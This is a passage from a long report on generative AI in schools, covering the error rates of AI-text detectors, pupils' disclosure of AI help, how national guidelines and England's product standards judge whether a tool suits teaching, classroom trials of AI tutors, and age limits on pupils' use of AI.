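Suppose a detector catches 80% of undeclared AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 40 of 200 essays contain undeclared AI text, the detector catches 32 of them and flags about 3 honest essays, so roughly 9% of its flags are wrong. If only 10 do, it catches 8 and flags about 4 honest ones, so roughly 32% of its flags are wrong. When few pupils use undeclared AI, a teacher who treats a flag as proof would therefore punish a group that includes a large share of innocent pupils.

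The risk of a false flag also adds up over a school year. At a 2% error rate, a pupil who writes 20 honest essays would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98²⁰) if the errors fell at random. However, the errors probably don't fall at random. In a 2024 Common Sense Media survey that the Illinois State Board of Education cites, Black teenagers reported more often than Latino or white teenagers that teachers had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated. The survey relies on pupils' own accounts, but its respondents were schoolchildren, unlike the participants in the experiments on trust.

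The Illinois State Board of Education warns teachers not to treat the results of AI detection tools as proof, and wants pupils to have a chance to explain themselves and appeal. The Chinese Ministry of Education tells teachers not to rely too much on such tools, but lists plagiarism detection among the useful things AI can do with homework. Austria's portal sends every consenting pupil's paper to Turnitin, so it is important that a supervisor who knows the pupil reads the result.

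### Does disclosure punish honest pupils?

Supporters see disclosure as part of learning to write honestly. Pupils already learn to cite books, and saying that a chatbot suggested an argument is the same habit. Disclosure also shows the teacher what the pupil still needs to practise. Critics object that pupils who disclose get lower marks, or at least a more suspicious reader, than classmates who use AI and say nothing.

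Who is right depends largely on how disclosure affects the mark. Suppose an essay would earn 70 points, and the teacher deducts 10 for declared AI help but gives zero if she discovers undeclared help. If the chance of discovery is q, a pupil who declares the help gets 60 points, and one who hides it gets 70(1 − q) on average. A pupil who cares only about marks therefore does better by hiding it whenever q is below 10/70, or about 14%. With unreliable detectors, q could easily be that low. If the teacher deducts nothing for declared help, hiding it never raises the average mark.

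A graded scale can remove the deduction, because pupils know before they start that a level 2 declaration describes something their teacher allowed. This answers the critics for pupils who stay within their level, but not for a pupil who lets the chatbot write two paragraphs of a level 2 essay, because declaring it would mean admitting she broke the rules. A school that wants such pupils to declare what they did could let them write the essay again instead of giving them zero.

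This calculation leaves out conscience, which surely matters to many children, and the example adults set them. A teacher who marks with AI without saying so is in a weak position to demand that pupils declare their own use.

### Redesigned assessment

Most proposed remedies rely less on the declaration than on other evidence of how the pupil worked. German education ministers want assignments that draw on pupils' own experience and make them reflect and argue. Ivaniuk and Parashchenko find a wider shift in European documents towards drafts, work logs and oral components, because attempts to detect AI text have proved unreliable. The Illinois State Board of Education recommends short "decision logs", in which pupils record where they used AI, what they accepted or rejected, and why. Gajitos reports in *How UAE teachers identify and address AI-generated schoolwork* that teachers in the Emirates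 also rely more on pupils' explanations, drafts and familiar mistakes than on detection tools.

A chatbot can also write the logs. Drafts are somewhat harder to fake, especially if pupils write the first one by hand in class. They could spend twenty minutes of a lesson on their own arguments before anyone opens a laptop, and the teacher could then compare this draft with the final essay.

Conversations with pupils are even harder to fake, but they take time. A teacher with 120 pupils who spends ten minutes with each needs 20 hours for a single essay. Picking 20 pupils at random would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and give each pupil a 17% chance of having to explain their essay. If these conversations always revealed undeclared help, that chance would exceed the 14% in the example, and pupils would no longer gain from hiding it.

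Conversations with pupils about their work won't always reveal AI use, and they can also wrongly suggest it. A shy pupil, or one who is still learning the language, may give a poor account of an essay she wrote herself. Detectors have tended to misjudge some of these same pupils, so a teacher who has doubts after the conversation should look at the drafts before deciding anything.

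## Pedagogical suitability: what the principle asks and how documents make it specific

A pupil can declare every use of a chatbot and still learn nothing from the work, so a school also has to decide whether a tool belongs in the lesson. The Alberta team found no test for this in the 2021 documents, but later guidelines supply parts of one. Together they cover the principle's three requirements (a teaching aim, a fit with the learner's age and needs, and evidence of learning) and add a fourth, that the teacher continues to make the decisions.

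A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. The app that scored a seven-year-old's reading has a clear aim and may well suit her age. But the school used the score instead of the teacher's judgment to choose her reading group, so the app fails the test on teachers' decisions.

### What a school would need to see

A teaching aim is useful here only if it names something pupils will be able to do without the tool. An aim such as "add fractions with different denominators on paper by half-term" lets a teacher ask what the software contributes, whereas "improve maths" fits any maths product. *Inteligência Artificial na Educação Básica* (Menezes and Ariza, 2026), a guide from Brazil's education ministry, advises local school authorities to write down the aim, how it connects to their wider goals, why AI is preferable to a solution without it, and how they will balance opportunities with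 responsible use. The reason for preferring AI is probably the hardest to write, because alternatives such as paper fraction strips are cheap and need no privacy notice.

To judge whether a product suits its pupils' ages and needs, a school must know the supplier's stated age range and have some sign that children of that age have used the product successfully. A range of "ages 5 to 16" should worry a buyer, since instructions written for a teenager are no use to a child learning to read. Menezes and Ariza give the example of a chatbot tutor for grades 6 to 9 that uses generic language and doesn't match the school's curriculum, while the pupils stop solving problems together. A teacher could spot the language problem in ten minutes by watching three pupils use the tutor, preferably including one who struggles with reading. The curriculum mismatch takes longer to find, because somebody has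 to compare the content with the school's plans.

Evidence that a tool helps pupils learn is the hardest criterion for a single school to check. The most convincing evidence would be a study in which some pupils used the tool, similar pupils did not, and both groups later took the same test without it. Menezes and Ariza also ask whether the developer funded the research. Usage figures are not enough, since a million logins may only mean that many schools bought the product.

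Where there is no such study, a school can run a pilot. Both editions of the European Commission's guidelines suggest trying a tool with one group of pupils and judging it on learning outcomes, value for money and ethical use. A small pilot will quickly expose software that crashes or confuses children, but it is poor at measuring learning. Suppose one group of n pupils uses the tool, another group of n doesn't, and their test marks have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest true difference in average marks that the pilot would detect four times in five is about:

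smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

With two classes of 25 and a standard deviation of 15 points, the smallest difference a pilot can reliably detect is 12 points, which would be a very large gain from one piece of software. With 200 pupils in each group, it falls to about 4 points. The real thresholds are higher in both cases, because classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble one another. Pilots meant to measure learning are therefore a job for a local authority or a ministry.

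The teacher's control is the easiest to check, because a school can ask for a trial account. Menezes and Ariza ask whether teachers can see the criteria behind automatic assessment and change the marks and comments. A teacher could change a mark from 4 to 7 and then look at the next exercise. If the software still chooses it as if the pupil had scored 4, the change affected only the displayed mark.

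Menezes and Ariza also want teachers to be free not to use a tool, without pressure or penalty. This freedom depends on the head teacher and the school authority, so no product feature can guarantee it.

### How the guidelines word the tests

The 2022 edition of the European Commission's guidelines uses the term "justified choice" to mean that schools should justify their collective choices with knowledge, facts and data, make them together with the people concerned, and be able to explain them. A head teacher who buys a tutoring system because of an impressive demonstration at a trade fair has not made a justified choice.

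The 2022 edition also listed skills for teachers, who should be "able to explain what evidence has been used" to justify a system in the classroom, know that AI may benefit some learners more than others, and explain the main assumptions about teaching behind a system. The 2026 revision keeps the definition of justified choice almost word for word but drops the list of skills, which contained the clearest statement about evidence. It now warns that schools may be unable to give up some systems once these are part of school routines, and gives this as a reason to introduce them gradually.

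The revision's most direct question on suitability is whether the AI's suggestions "make pedagogical sense" in the teacher's lesson planning and match the curriculum. This question is under "Transparency and explainability", and the 2022 question about expected learning outcomes was under transparency too, so a reader who compared the documents by heading would miss both questions.

UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI says that, before adopting a tool, institutions should make sure it causes no predictable harm, is educationally effective for learners of the relevant age and ability, and follows sound teaching principles. This single recommendation covers most of what pedagogical suitability involves, but a village school with four teachers has nobody to carry it out. UNESCO is also unusually frank about the evidence. Its tables label possible applications, such as one-to-one coaching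 in a foreign language, "potential but unproven uses".

Australia's 2023 framework puts teaching and learning first among its six principles. Generative AI should enhance teaching and learning, support critical thinking rather than restrict it, and respect teachers as the subject experts in the classroom. Pupils should also learn how the tools work and how to use them honestly. The principle's most concrete provision is that schoolwork should make clear how pupils may or may not use AI. A principal could check this by reading the last ten assignments. The principle doesn't require evidence that a tool improves learning.

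Brazil's ministry published two guidance documents in 2026, separate from the National Education Council's binding rules. Dal Fabbro, Sanita and colleagues (2026) cover preschool to postgraduate study in *Referencial para Desenvolvimento e Uso Responsáveis de Inteligência Artificial na Educação*. They consider AI legitimate only when it is subordinate to the institution's teaching project and the constitutional right to education, and they treat human supervision as non-negotiable.

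The guide by Menezes and Ariza adds detail for basic education. Under its first principle, *intencionalidade pedagógica* (deliberate teaching purpose), schools should adopt AI only if it has proved better than solutions without AI. Taken literally, this would exclude most products. Menezes and Ariza point out that evidence of effectiveness often comes from experimental settings very different from ordinary schools. Under their tenth principle, where evidence is insufficient, schools should adopt AI as a pilot with clear measures, a timetable and a way to reverse the adoption. If schools followed both principles, most educational AI in Brazil would be in pilots, and someone would have to decide at the end of each pilot whether to keep the product.

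The September recommendations of Russia's education ministry, summarised by Maria Agranovich (2026) in the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, always leave the final decision to the teacher, who is also responsible for the consequences of using AI. Teachers must check all AI material for factual accuracy, agreement with the federal education standard and the curriculum, and suitability to the pupils' age. AI should help pupils understand the material, not do their tasks for them.

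One activity the ministry suggests is having pupils find the mistake in an AI's answer, which has a clear aim and works because the AI is unreliable. However, teachers may be responsible for tools they would not have chosen, because the ministry gives priority to state education systems and to services built on Russian national AI models.

### England's standards for products

All these documents mainly address schools, teachers or education authorities. England's most technical text, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), instead sets out product safety standards for developers and suppliers, which schools may also use when they choose products. It is guidance, and most of its requirements begin with "we expect".

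The Department for Education's expectations have become much more specific in a year. The first version, in *Generative AI* (2025), focused on outcomes and did "not prescribe specific approaches". The update of 19 January 2026 added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, many of which prescribe what the software should do. The department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* explains that the standards on cognitive development are meant to prevent AI "acting as a substitute for cognitive development". The January text was still the reference in April, when a minister cited it in a parliamentary answer (Bailey, 2026, *Primary Education*).

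A supplier first states the product's purpose, including the learners' age, any special educational needs and the subject. It also picks from a list of use cases, such as assessment, digital assistant, or research and writing aid. If it adds features, it should review the stated purpose. Claims about the product's effects need "robust and transparent evidence", though the Department doesn't define "robust" or ask who paid for the research.

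The standards on cognitive development govern what happens when a pupil asks for help. Suppose a ten-year-old types "What is 2/3 + 1/4?" into a maths tutor that follows them:

1. The tutor doesn't give the answer, a full solution or a complete worked example by default. It asks him to try a first step or explain what he already understands.
2. If he is stuck, it gives a hint, perhaps by asking which number both 3 and 4 divide into.
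3. If he is still stuck, it gives part of the solution, for example that 2/3 is the same as 8/12.
4. It shows the full solution, 8/12 + 3/12 = 11/12, only after he has made a genuine attempt.
5. If he tries to switch to a mode that gives answers more freely, the tutor makes this harder or asks for the teacher's approval.

The tutor must also detect when pupils try to avoid thinking for themselves, which the Department calls cognitive offloading. Signs include clicking a button that reveals the solution, pasting text into an answer box, choosing a "complete this for me" option, and accepting an automatic suggestion that supplies most of the answer. The teacher should receive data on how often pupils ask for such help and how much of it the tutor gives.

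How often a pupil asks for the full answer and how often the software gives it can mean different things. Over 20 problems, one pupil might ask 12 times and get the answer 3 times, while another asks 4 times and gets it every time. The first pupil keeps trying to skip the work, and his teacher should probably talk to him. The software gives the second pupil the answer whenever she asks, which is a matter to raise with the supplier.

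Some of the signs will mislead. If a pupil writes an answer in a word processor and pastes it in, the software would record offloading even though she did her own thinking. As with programs that detect AI-written text, a high figure is a reason to look at the pupil's work but is not proof by itself.

Other standards concern how the product behaves towards children. It should have time limits, including a hard limit that pupils can't bypass, and a teacher who overrides it has to record why. It should avoid phrases such as "I think", which suggest a person, except in short role-plays such as language practice. It also shouldn't flatter pupils. Dal Fabbro and colleagues warn that some AI systems tend to confirm a user's mistaken premises, and England's standard addresses a similar concern by forbidding responses such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!"

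Developers should also publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review dates. Schools could then see what a developer expected its product to achieve and whether it had checked the results.

Meeting these requirements involves surveillance of pupils. A product can't report which pupils skip the thinking unless it records how each child works, and the standards also call for a record of how long each pupil uses it. Menezes and Ariza cite a similar practice as an example of a risk, in which a platform tracks each pupil's time and sends automatic alerts to families. In England, the reports go to teachers, and the Department wants products to store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and to restrict access to authorised staff. Still, the two ministries disagree about whether tracking a child's time on a platform protects the child.

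The standards also have gaps. Those on cognitive development list personalised learning tools, digital assistants and tools for engagement as examples of the products they cover. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits research and writing aids, the products most likely to write a pupil's essay. The standards do not require that teachers be able to change an automatic mark. They apply only to products that companies market or schools provide for education, so they do little for a pupil who opens a general chatbot at home.

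| Document | Teaching aim | Age and needs | Evidence of learning | Teacher's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2022 | Focus on expected learning outcomes | Interface tested with the age group | Teacher can explain it; pilot | Teacher involved while the AI is in use |
| European Commission, 2026 | Fits the lesson and curriculum | Takes age and comprehension into account | Pilot | Teacher can adjust suggestions before pupils use them |
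| UNESCO, 2023 | Sound teaching principles | Works for the learners' age and ability | Institution checks before adoption | Human agency as a general principle |
| Australia, 2023 | Enhances teaching and learning | Not in the teaching principle | Not in the teaching principle | Teachers respected as experts |
| Menezes and Ariza | Written aim, with a reason for using AI | Content suits age and stage | Independent research, or a reversible pilot | Teacher can change marks and decline the tool |
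| Agranovich, on Russia | Helps pupils understand | Teacher checks age fit | None reported | Teacher decides and is responsible |
| Department for Education, 2026 | Stated purpose and subject | Stated age and special needs | Needed for suppliers' claims | Reports to teachers; approval for some modes |

### A general sentence and a checkable one

The distance between the most general and the most specific wording is easiest to see with two requirements next to each other.

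| | Dal Fabbro and colleagues | Department for Education |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | AI systems should strengthen meaningful learning | A product should show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt" |
| Who has to act | Not specified | The developer |
| A clear breach | Hard to name | The product solves the problem for a pupil who has tried nothing |
| How to check | A long study of pupils' learning | Ask for the answer without trying |

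A teacher can quickly check the English requirement by giving the tutor a fractions problem and asking for the solution immediately, again after typing a random number, and a third time after making a realistic mistake, such as adding the numerators and the denominators. A good tutor refuses the first two requests and explains after the third. A tutor that gives the solution after the random number counts any input as an attempt, and children will discover this quickly.

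The word "genuine" still requires judgement, so the English text is also partly vague, though much less so. The Department seems to know this, as it is developing an online resource with the University of Oxford to show what the standards mean in practice. The university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples for the resource.

A precise rule has a drawback too, because it covers less. A tutor could pass all three of the teacher's tests and still give hints that confuse children. The Brazilian sentence covers that failure, but it gives the teacher no way to prove it.

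### Is the principle too vague to refuse anything?

Critics can object that no product would ever fail a test of pedagogical suitability, because any supplier can name a teaching aim, state an age range and promise that teachers remain in charge. A "no" to one of the Commission's questions leads to follow-up rather than refusal, so a school that doubts whether a product is pedagogically suitable may end up asking the company that sells it.

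More precise standards only partly solve this, because suppliers can assess themselves. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each of England's standards. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the Department to develop the standards. The table may be accurate, and the Department holds suppliers responsible for compliance, but a school that relies on such a table without trying the product is trusting the supplier's own assessment.

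Most American state guidelines list "personalised learning" as a use for AI. The phrase sounds like proof that a tool suits the pupil, but it has no settled meaning. The Commission's 2022 list of skills mentions systems that adapt the content, the learning path or the teaching approach, which are different things. One app might replace the names in a word problem with players from a child's favourite football team. Another might detect that the child adds the denominators when adding fractions, and give her exercises on that mistake. Both could be called personalised, but only the second uses information about her maths.

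The Commission's glossaries do little to clarify personalised learning. The 2022 edition describes machine learning as "a form of personalised learning", which confuses a technique for building software with a way of teaching. The 2026 edition corrects this but has no entry for personalised learning. It defines adaptive learning as AI that personalises education by adjusting to individual needs, which explains one term by the other. The entry includes a useful warning that such systems can hold pupils back from harder tasks if they rely only on past performance.

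Menezes and Ariza describe a hypothetical case in which a system correctly finds that a pupil has a gap in fractions and gives him a sequence of exercises on it. The system personalises his learning as advertised, but he spends so long on fractions that he misses what the rest of the class is studying, comes to dislike maths and feels singled out. They therefore ask how a tool balances personalisation with learning together, and so at least recognise that personalisation can go too far.

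England handles the term "personalised learning" best. The Department lists "personalised learning and accessibility" as a use case, covering customised learning pathways, adaptive content and accessible formats. A product with this use case comes under the standards on cognitive development, which cover hints, pupils' attempts and reports to teachers. The supplier gets no credit for suitability just by selecting it.

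The usual defence of vague guidance is that teachers need room for judgement, and it has considerable merit. A tool that prints full solutions would ruin a first lesson on adding fractions but be very useful the night before a test. A product label cannot establish whether the tool is suitable, because that depends on what the class has recently done, which only the teacher knows.

Precise rules can also be wrong. England's standards state that products should not show complete worked examples by default, and the exception they mention is the review of prior knowledge. Yet since the 1980s psychologists have repeatedly found that beginners often learn well from worked examples, which suggests that pupils may need them most when a topic is new. A teacher who introduces long division with a compliant AI tutor may have to put the worked example on the board herself, which is easy enough. But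 a ministry that turned the standard into law would entrench a disputed theory of teaching.

The reply is strongest for the teaching aim and much weaker for the other three tests. A ministry could require suppliers to disclose whether they have tried a product with eight-year-olds, whether independent research on it exists, and whether a changed mark stays changed. These are facts that don't depend on a teacher's judgement, and requiring suppliers to disclose them wouldn't tell anyone how to teach. Teachers also need the power to refuse a product if they are to act on their judgement. If the school authority has already paid for three years of a tutoring system and counts how often each class logs in, a teacher who decides that it doesn't suit her pupils can do little about it.

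## What classroom experiments say about pedagogical suitability

UNESCO, Brazil's education ministry and England's Department for Education all want evidence that an AI tool helps pupils learn. There are a few dozen sound experiments, mostly with university students and almost none with children under 11. The best-known one shows why the evidence has to come from tests taken without the tool.

### An open chatbot, a tutor and a textbook

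*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, to three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions.

In every session a teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. Pupils then practised on their own, and finally sat an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both parts counted towards pupils' grades. The groups differed only in the help they had during practice:

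- The control group used the textbook and notes.
- The "GPT Base" group also had a chat window much like ChatGPT. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a short instruction to help with the problem.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same window and the same model, but with much longer hidden instructions. For each problem, teachers had supplied the solution, the usual mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The instructions also told the model to give hints and never the full solution.

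In one problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil asked for the answer, GPT Base would typically solve the problem for him. GPT Tutor would ask what he had done so far, or what he knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If he said that the slope was 2 (it is 2/3), GPT Tutor would point out that he had to rearrange the equation before reading off the slope.

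The table gives average marks out of 100, after the researchers' adjustments for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% and did not change exam marks.

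### Why practice marks rose and exam marks fell

Pupils seem to have let the chatbot do the work, rather than been misled by its mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If pupils had learned faulty methods from it, they would have done worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where its reasoning was often wrong, but they did no worse than usual. Arithmetic slips also lowered their practice marks about as much as faulty reasoning did, although a high-school pupil who read the working could have caught many of the slips.

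Both results suggest that pupils copied the answers without reading them closely. The chat logs support this, since pupils most often asked GPT Base for the answer. The practice marks therefore mostly measured the chatbot's ability rather than the pupils' own, which the exam measured.

Pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages, spent 13% more time with the tool and more often tried the problem themselves. It's unclear which design change mattered most, because GPT Tutor both gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions. Together, the changes prevented the harm to exam results but didn't measurably improve them, even though practice marks more than doubled.

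Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A school that judged its pilot by practice scores or a pupil survey would have approved both tools.

The model dates from 2023, and today's models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but the result is probably still relevant. When both kinds of error are set to zero in the researchers' regression, the estimated loss from using GPT Base falls from 5.4 exam marks to 3.5, though the lower estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. Pupils are also more tempted to copy from a reliable chatbot.

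The setting is a more serious limit, because the experiment covered one subject in one school over a few weeks of lessons, when chatbots were still new. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" and that long-term learning needs much more research.

### How many studies meet a reasonable standard

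Researchers at Stanford University's SCALE Initiative collect papers on AI in education and pick out those that can show cause and effect. These are randomised trials and quasi-experiments, which compare similar groups without random assignment. The researchers use the standard in the US Department of Education's handbook for judging such research, which includes, for instance, whether the groups were alike at the start and whether the test was reliable.

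*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 818 papers in March and kept 20. Fourteen of these tested tools for students, seven in universities and seven with high-school pupils. In the November update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues examined another 868 papers and kept 32, bringing the total to 52, of which 42 test tools for students. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and only five in American schools.

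The youngest pupils in the randomised trials of student tools were in grade 6, about age 11. Chris Agnew, one of the reviewers, says in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there is very little research on AI in early childhood. The review may have missed some good studies, because its collection consists mainly of preprints and a language model did the first round of screening. The review also leaves out older adaptive software.

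A primary school therefore can't cite this review to meet UNESCO's recommendation that a tool be effective for learners of the relevant age. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites one study in which primary pupils solved word problems better with a ChatGPT-based tutor, but calls the study promising but not yet generalisable. It also gives a reason to expect more trouble with younger children, who are still learning to judge whether they have understood something and are less likely to question a chatbot's answer.

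Evidence on lasting effects is nearly as limited. Some American studies found that gains persisted three days to a week later, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether AI produces long-term gains. That is a problem for a principle about schooling, since children learn fractions at ten to use them in algebra at thirteen.

### Trials with school pupils in 2025 and 2026

Most trials report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If 100 pupils lined up in order of their maths scores, an effect of 0.08 would move a pupil in the middle up about three places. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an effect of −0.19 for GPT Base in the Turkish exam, which would move the same pupil back seven or eight places.

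The main trial with primary pupils tested Maths-Whizz, a program that estimates each child's level and adapts the exercises to it. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,369 pupils in 63 English schools. Some year groups used the program and others carried on as usual. The effect size was 0.08, or one month's extra progress, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme*. For children eligible for free school meals it was 0.14, or two months. Pupils used the program for about 32 minutes a week, well below the recommended 45 to 60.

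This is the kind of evidence the guidelines ask for, because an independent organisation ran the trial on a large scale with young children. But the evaluators describe an adaptive tutor, not generative AI, so a school can't use the result to justify giving seven-year-olds a chatbot.

Khanmigo, the chatbot built into the exercise site Khan Academy, is configured to coach pupils rather than give them answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year test of it in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy's exercises produce without AI. Most pupils hardly used the chatbot. The median pupil wrote to it on a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Her messages were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

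The most common problem with a tool that refuses to hand over answers may thus be that pupils ignore it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with this by varying the rules around an AI tutor. Some pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The AI slowed everyone's practice and produced no overall gain on a later test. The only encouraging result came from combining the AI with the three-in-a-row rule, but it was marginal and mostly confined to one exercise that pupils had practised.

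The largest gain comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in which teachers used Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on aims the teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. The effect was 0.26, enough to move an average pupil past about ten others in a group of 100. However, Google was testing its own product. The comparison group also had ordinary lessons, so the pair work and planning may account for some of the gain. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more, whereas Maths-Whizz helped poorer children most.

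Google also took part in a British trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), in which human tutors checked every message that an AI drafted before a pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with almost no changes, and their pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor working without AI. This is about as much human oversight as any guideline could require, but a teacher with thirty pupils typing at once could not provide it.

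| Study | Pupils | Use of the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aston and colleagues | 10,369 in England, ages 6 to 10 | About 32 minutes a week | +0.08 on a standard maths test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 US middle schools, about ages 11 to 14 | Two years of daily remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | 6,997 in US grades 6 to 8 | Hints during maths practice | No overall gain on a delayed test |
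| Google | 1,763 in Sierra Leone, junior secondary | Half of maths lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 in maths |
| LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi | 165 in the UK, ages 13 to 15 | Seven weeks of supervised chat tutoring | 5.5 percentage points better than human tutors alone on the next topic |

Cheap alternatives such as note-taking can do better than AI. Walker and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) in which 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot, though pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Menezes and Ariza ask Brazilian schools why AI is preferable to a solution without it, and a school using only the chatbot would have had no good answer in this case.

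### Why approving a product by name settles little

GPT Base and GPT Tutor would have shared one entry on a list of approved software. They used the same model and interface and differed only in their hidden instructions, yet only GPT Base lowered exam marks. To be useful, an approval would also have to state the settings, the task and whether pupils can get the answer without trying.

Reviewers have reached similar conclusions. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) finds that handing tasks to generative AI improves performance without real learning gains unless clear teaching principles guide its use. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) concludes that AI tutors can teach, depending on how they structure the work, how pupils engage and what the alternative is.

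Hints do not always work better than answers. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026), also in the Stanford review, 199 American college students learned more when the AI gave the answer and an explanation at once than when it offered encouragement and hints first. England's standards require roughly the hints-first approach. The difference may lie in the learners, since adults who sign up for a study aren't trying to finish their homework. But nobody has run the comparison with nine-year-olds, so the English rule relies on a plausible guess about how they would respond.

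Teacher control, another criterion in the guidelines, doesn't guarantee good results either. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (2026) gave Turkish teachers of grades 5 to 12 a chatbot for planning lessons and writing materials. The teachers had the final say but mostly accepted its output with little revision. After a semester, their pupils were less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam marks didn't change, but marks fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker results. This use of the chatbot would still meet a guideline that requires only that teachers be able to change the AI's output.

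Pupils can also use AI that their school hasn't approved. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) compared maths problems that pupils could easily paste into a chatbot with graph problems that they couldn't, on a platform that serves grade 5 to college. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when working unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who would otherwise get 60% right would get about 53%. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the data don't show who used a chatbot, but the pattern is hard to explain without chatbot use.

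### Waiting or running trials

Some people conclude from such thin evidence that schools should wait. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes parents in New York City who demanded a moratorium, and in September 2026 the city paused pupils' use of AI tools in elementary and middle schools for a year. The Turkish result is a good argument for waiting, because the pupils gave no sign of the harm and it did not show in their practice marks. A six-year-old could lose more, since later schooling depends on reading and arithmetic, and she loses little by going a year without a chatbot.

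The other response is to run careful trials, on the grounds that a city that pauses for a year learns nothing about seven-year-olds and chatbots unless someone elsewhere tests them. Meanwhile, some children will use chatbots at home without any hints or limits. England's government plans to try out AI tutoring in schools and says it could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year within two years. In *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports that experts said the evidence was "in its infancy". Announcing the number of beneficiaries before the results are in makes it harder for a ministry to report that a tool didn't work.

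Trials are also slow compared with AI development. The Turkish experiment took place in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025, by which time schools could buy much better models. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes quick randomised trials that schools run themselves. It tests the idea by comparing Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams pupils take at 16, with pupils' ordinary revision. Such trials can keep up with new versions of a product but can't measure what pupils remember two years later.

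The experiments also have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.08 takes at least 2,450 pupils in each group, according to the formula for pilots in the previous section. That is far more than a single primary school has.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A ministry could keep chatbots out of ordinary lessons for young children and still allow trials with parents' consent, a comparison group and a later test without AI. Half of the classes could use the tool one term and the other half the next, if the first results justify it. At present, most of the research effort goes to older pupils. *Bridging the Gap*, a registered trial of an AI maths tutor that runs until June 2027, is another trial in American middle schools.

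## Age and school-stage limits: where national rules differ most

Almost nobody has run trials of AI tools with pupils under 11, but ministries have still had to decide whether young children may use AI in class, and their decisions differ widely. For example, a teacher might want her class of nine-year-olds to interview a chatbot that plays a sailor on a sixteenth-century ship. In Denmark, her school could decide whether to allow this. In the United Arab Emirates, the lesson would break the ministry's rules. Brazil's rules advise against it, and in China she could probably type the questions herself while the pupils suggest them. The Illinois guidance includes advice on how pupils of about that age should use AI writing helpers.

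### How to write a limit

Ministries regulate who may use AI in four basic ways, which they often combine. They can set a minimum age, set a limit by school year, require a teacher to lead the activity, or leave the decision to schools.

A minimum age is awkward to apply because pupils in the same class reach it at different times. If a chatbot has a minimum age of 13 and a class of 24 pupils turn 13 at an even rate over the school year, only 6 of them may use it after three months. The teacher then has to plan two lessons or wait until the youngest pupil turns 13, and waiting in effect turns the age limit into a school-year limit.

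A school-year limit applies the same rules to everyone in a class but ignores differences in age. A Brazilian 12-year-old who has repeated two years and is still in year 5 follows the rules meant for ten-year-olds.

A rule that requires a teacher can mean that she types the questions herself on a shared screen, that pupils type on their own tablets while she walks around, or that she approves a task they do at home. She can see every answer only when the screen is shared.

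### Brazil's rules by stage

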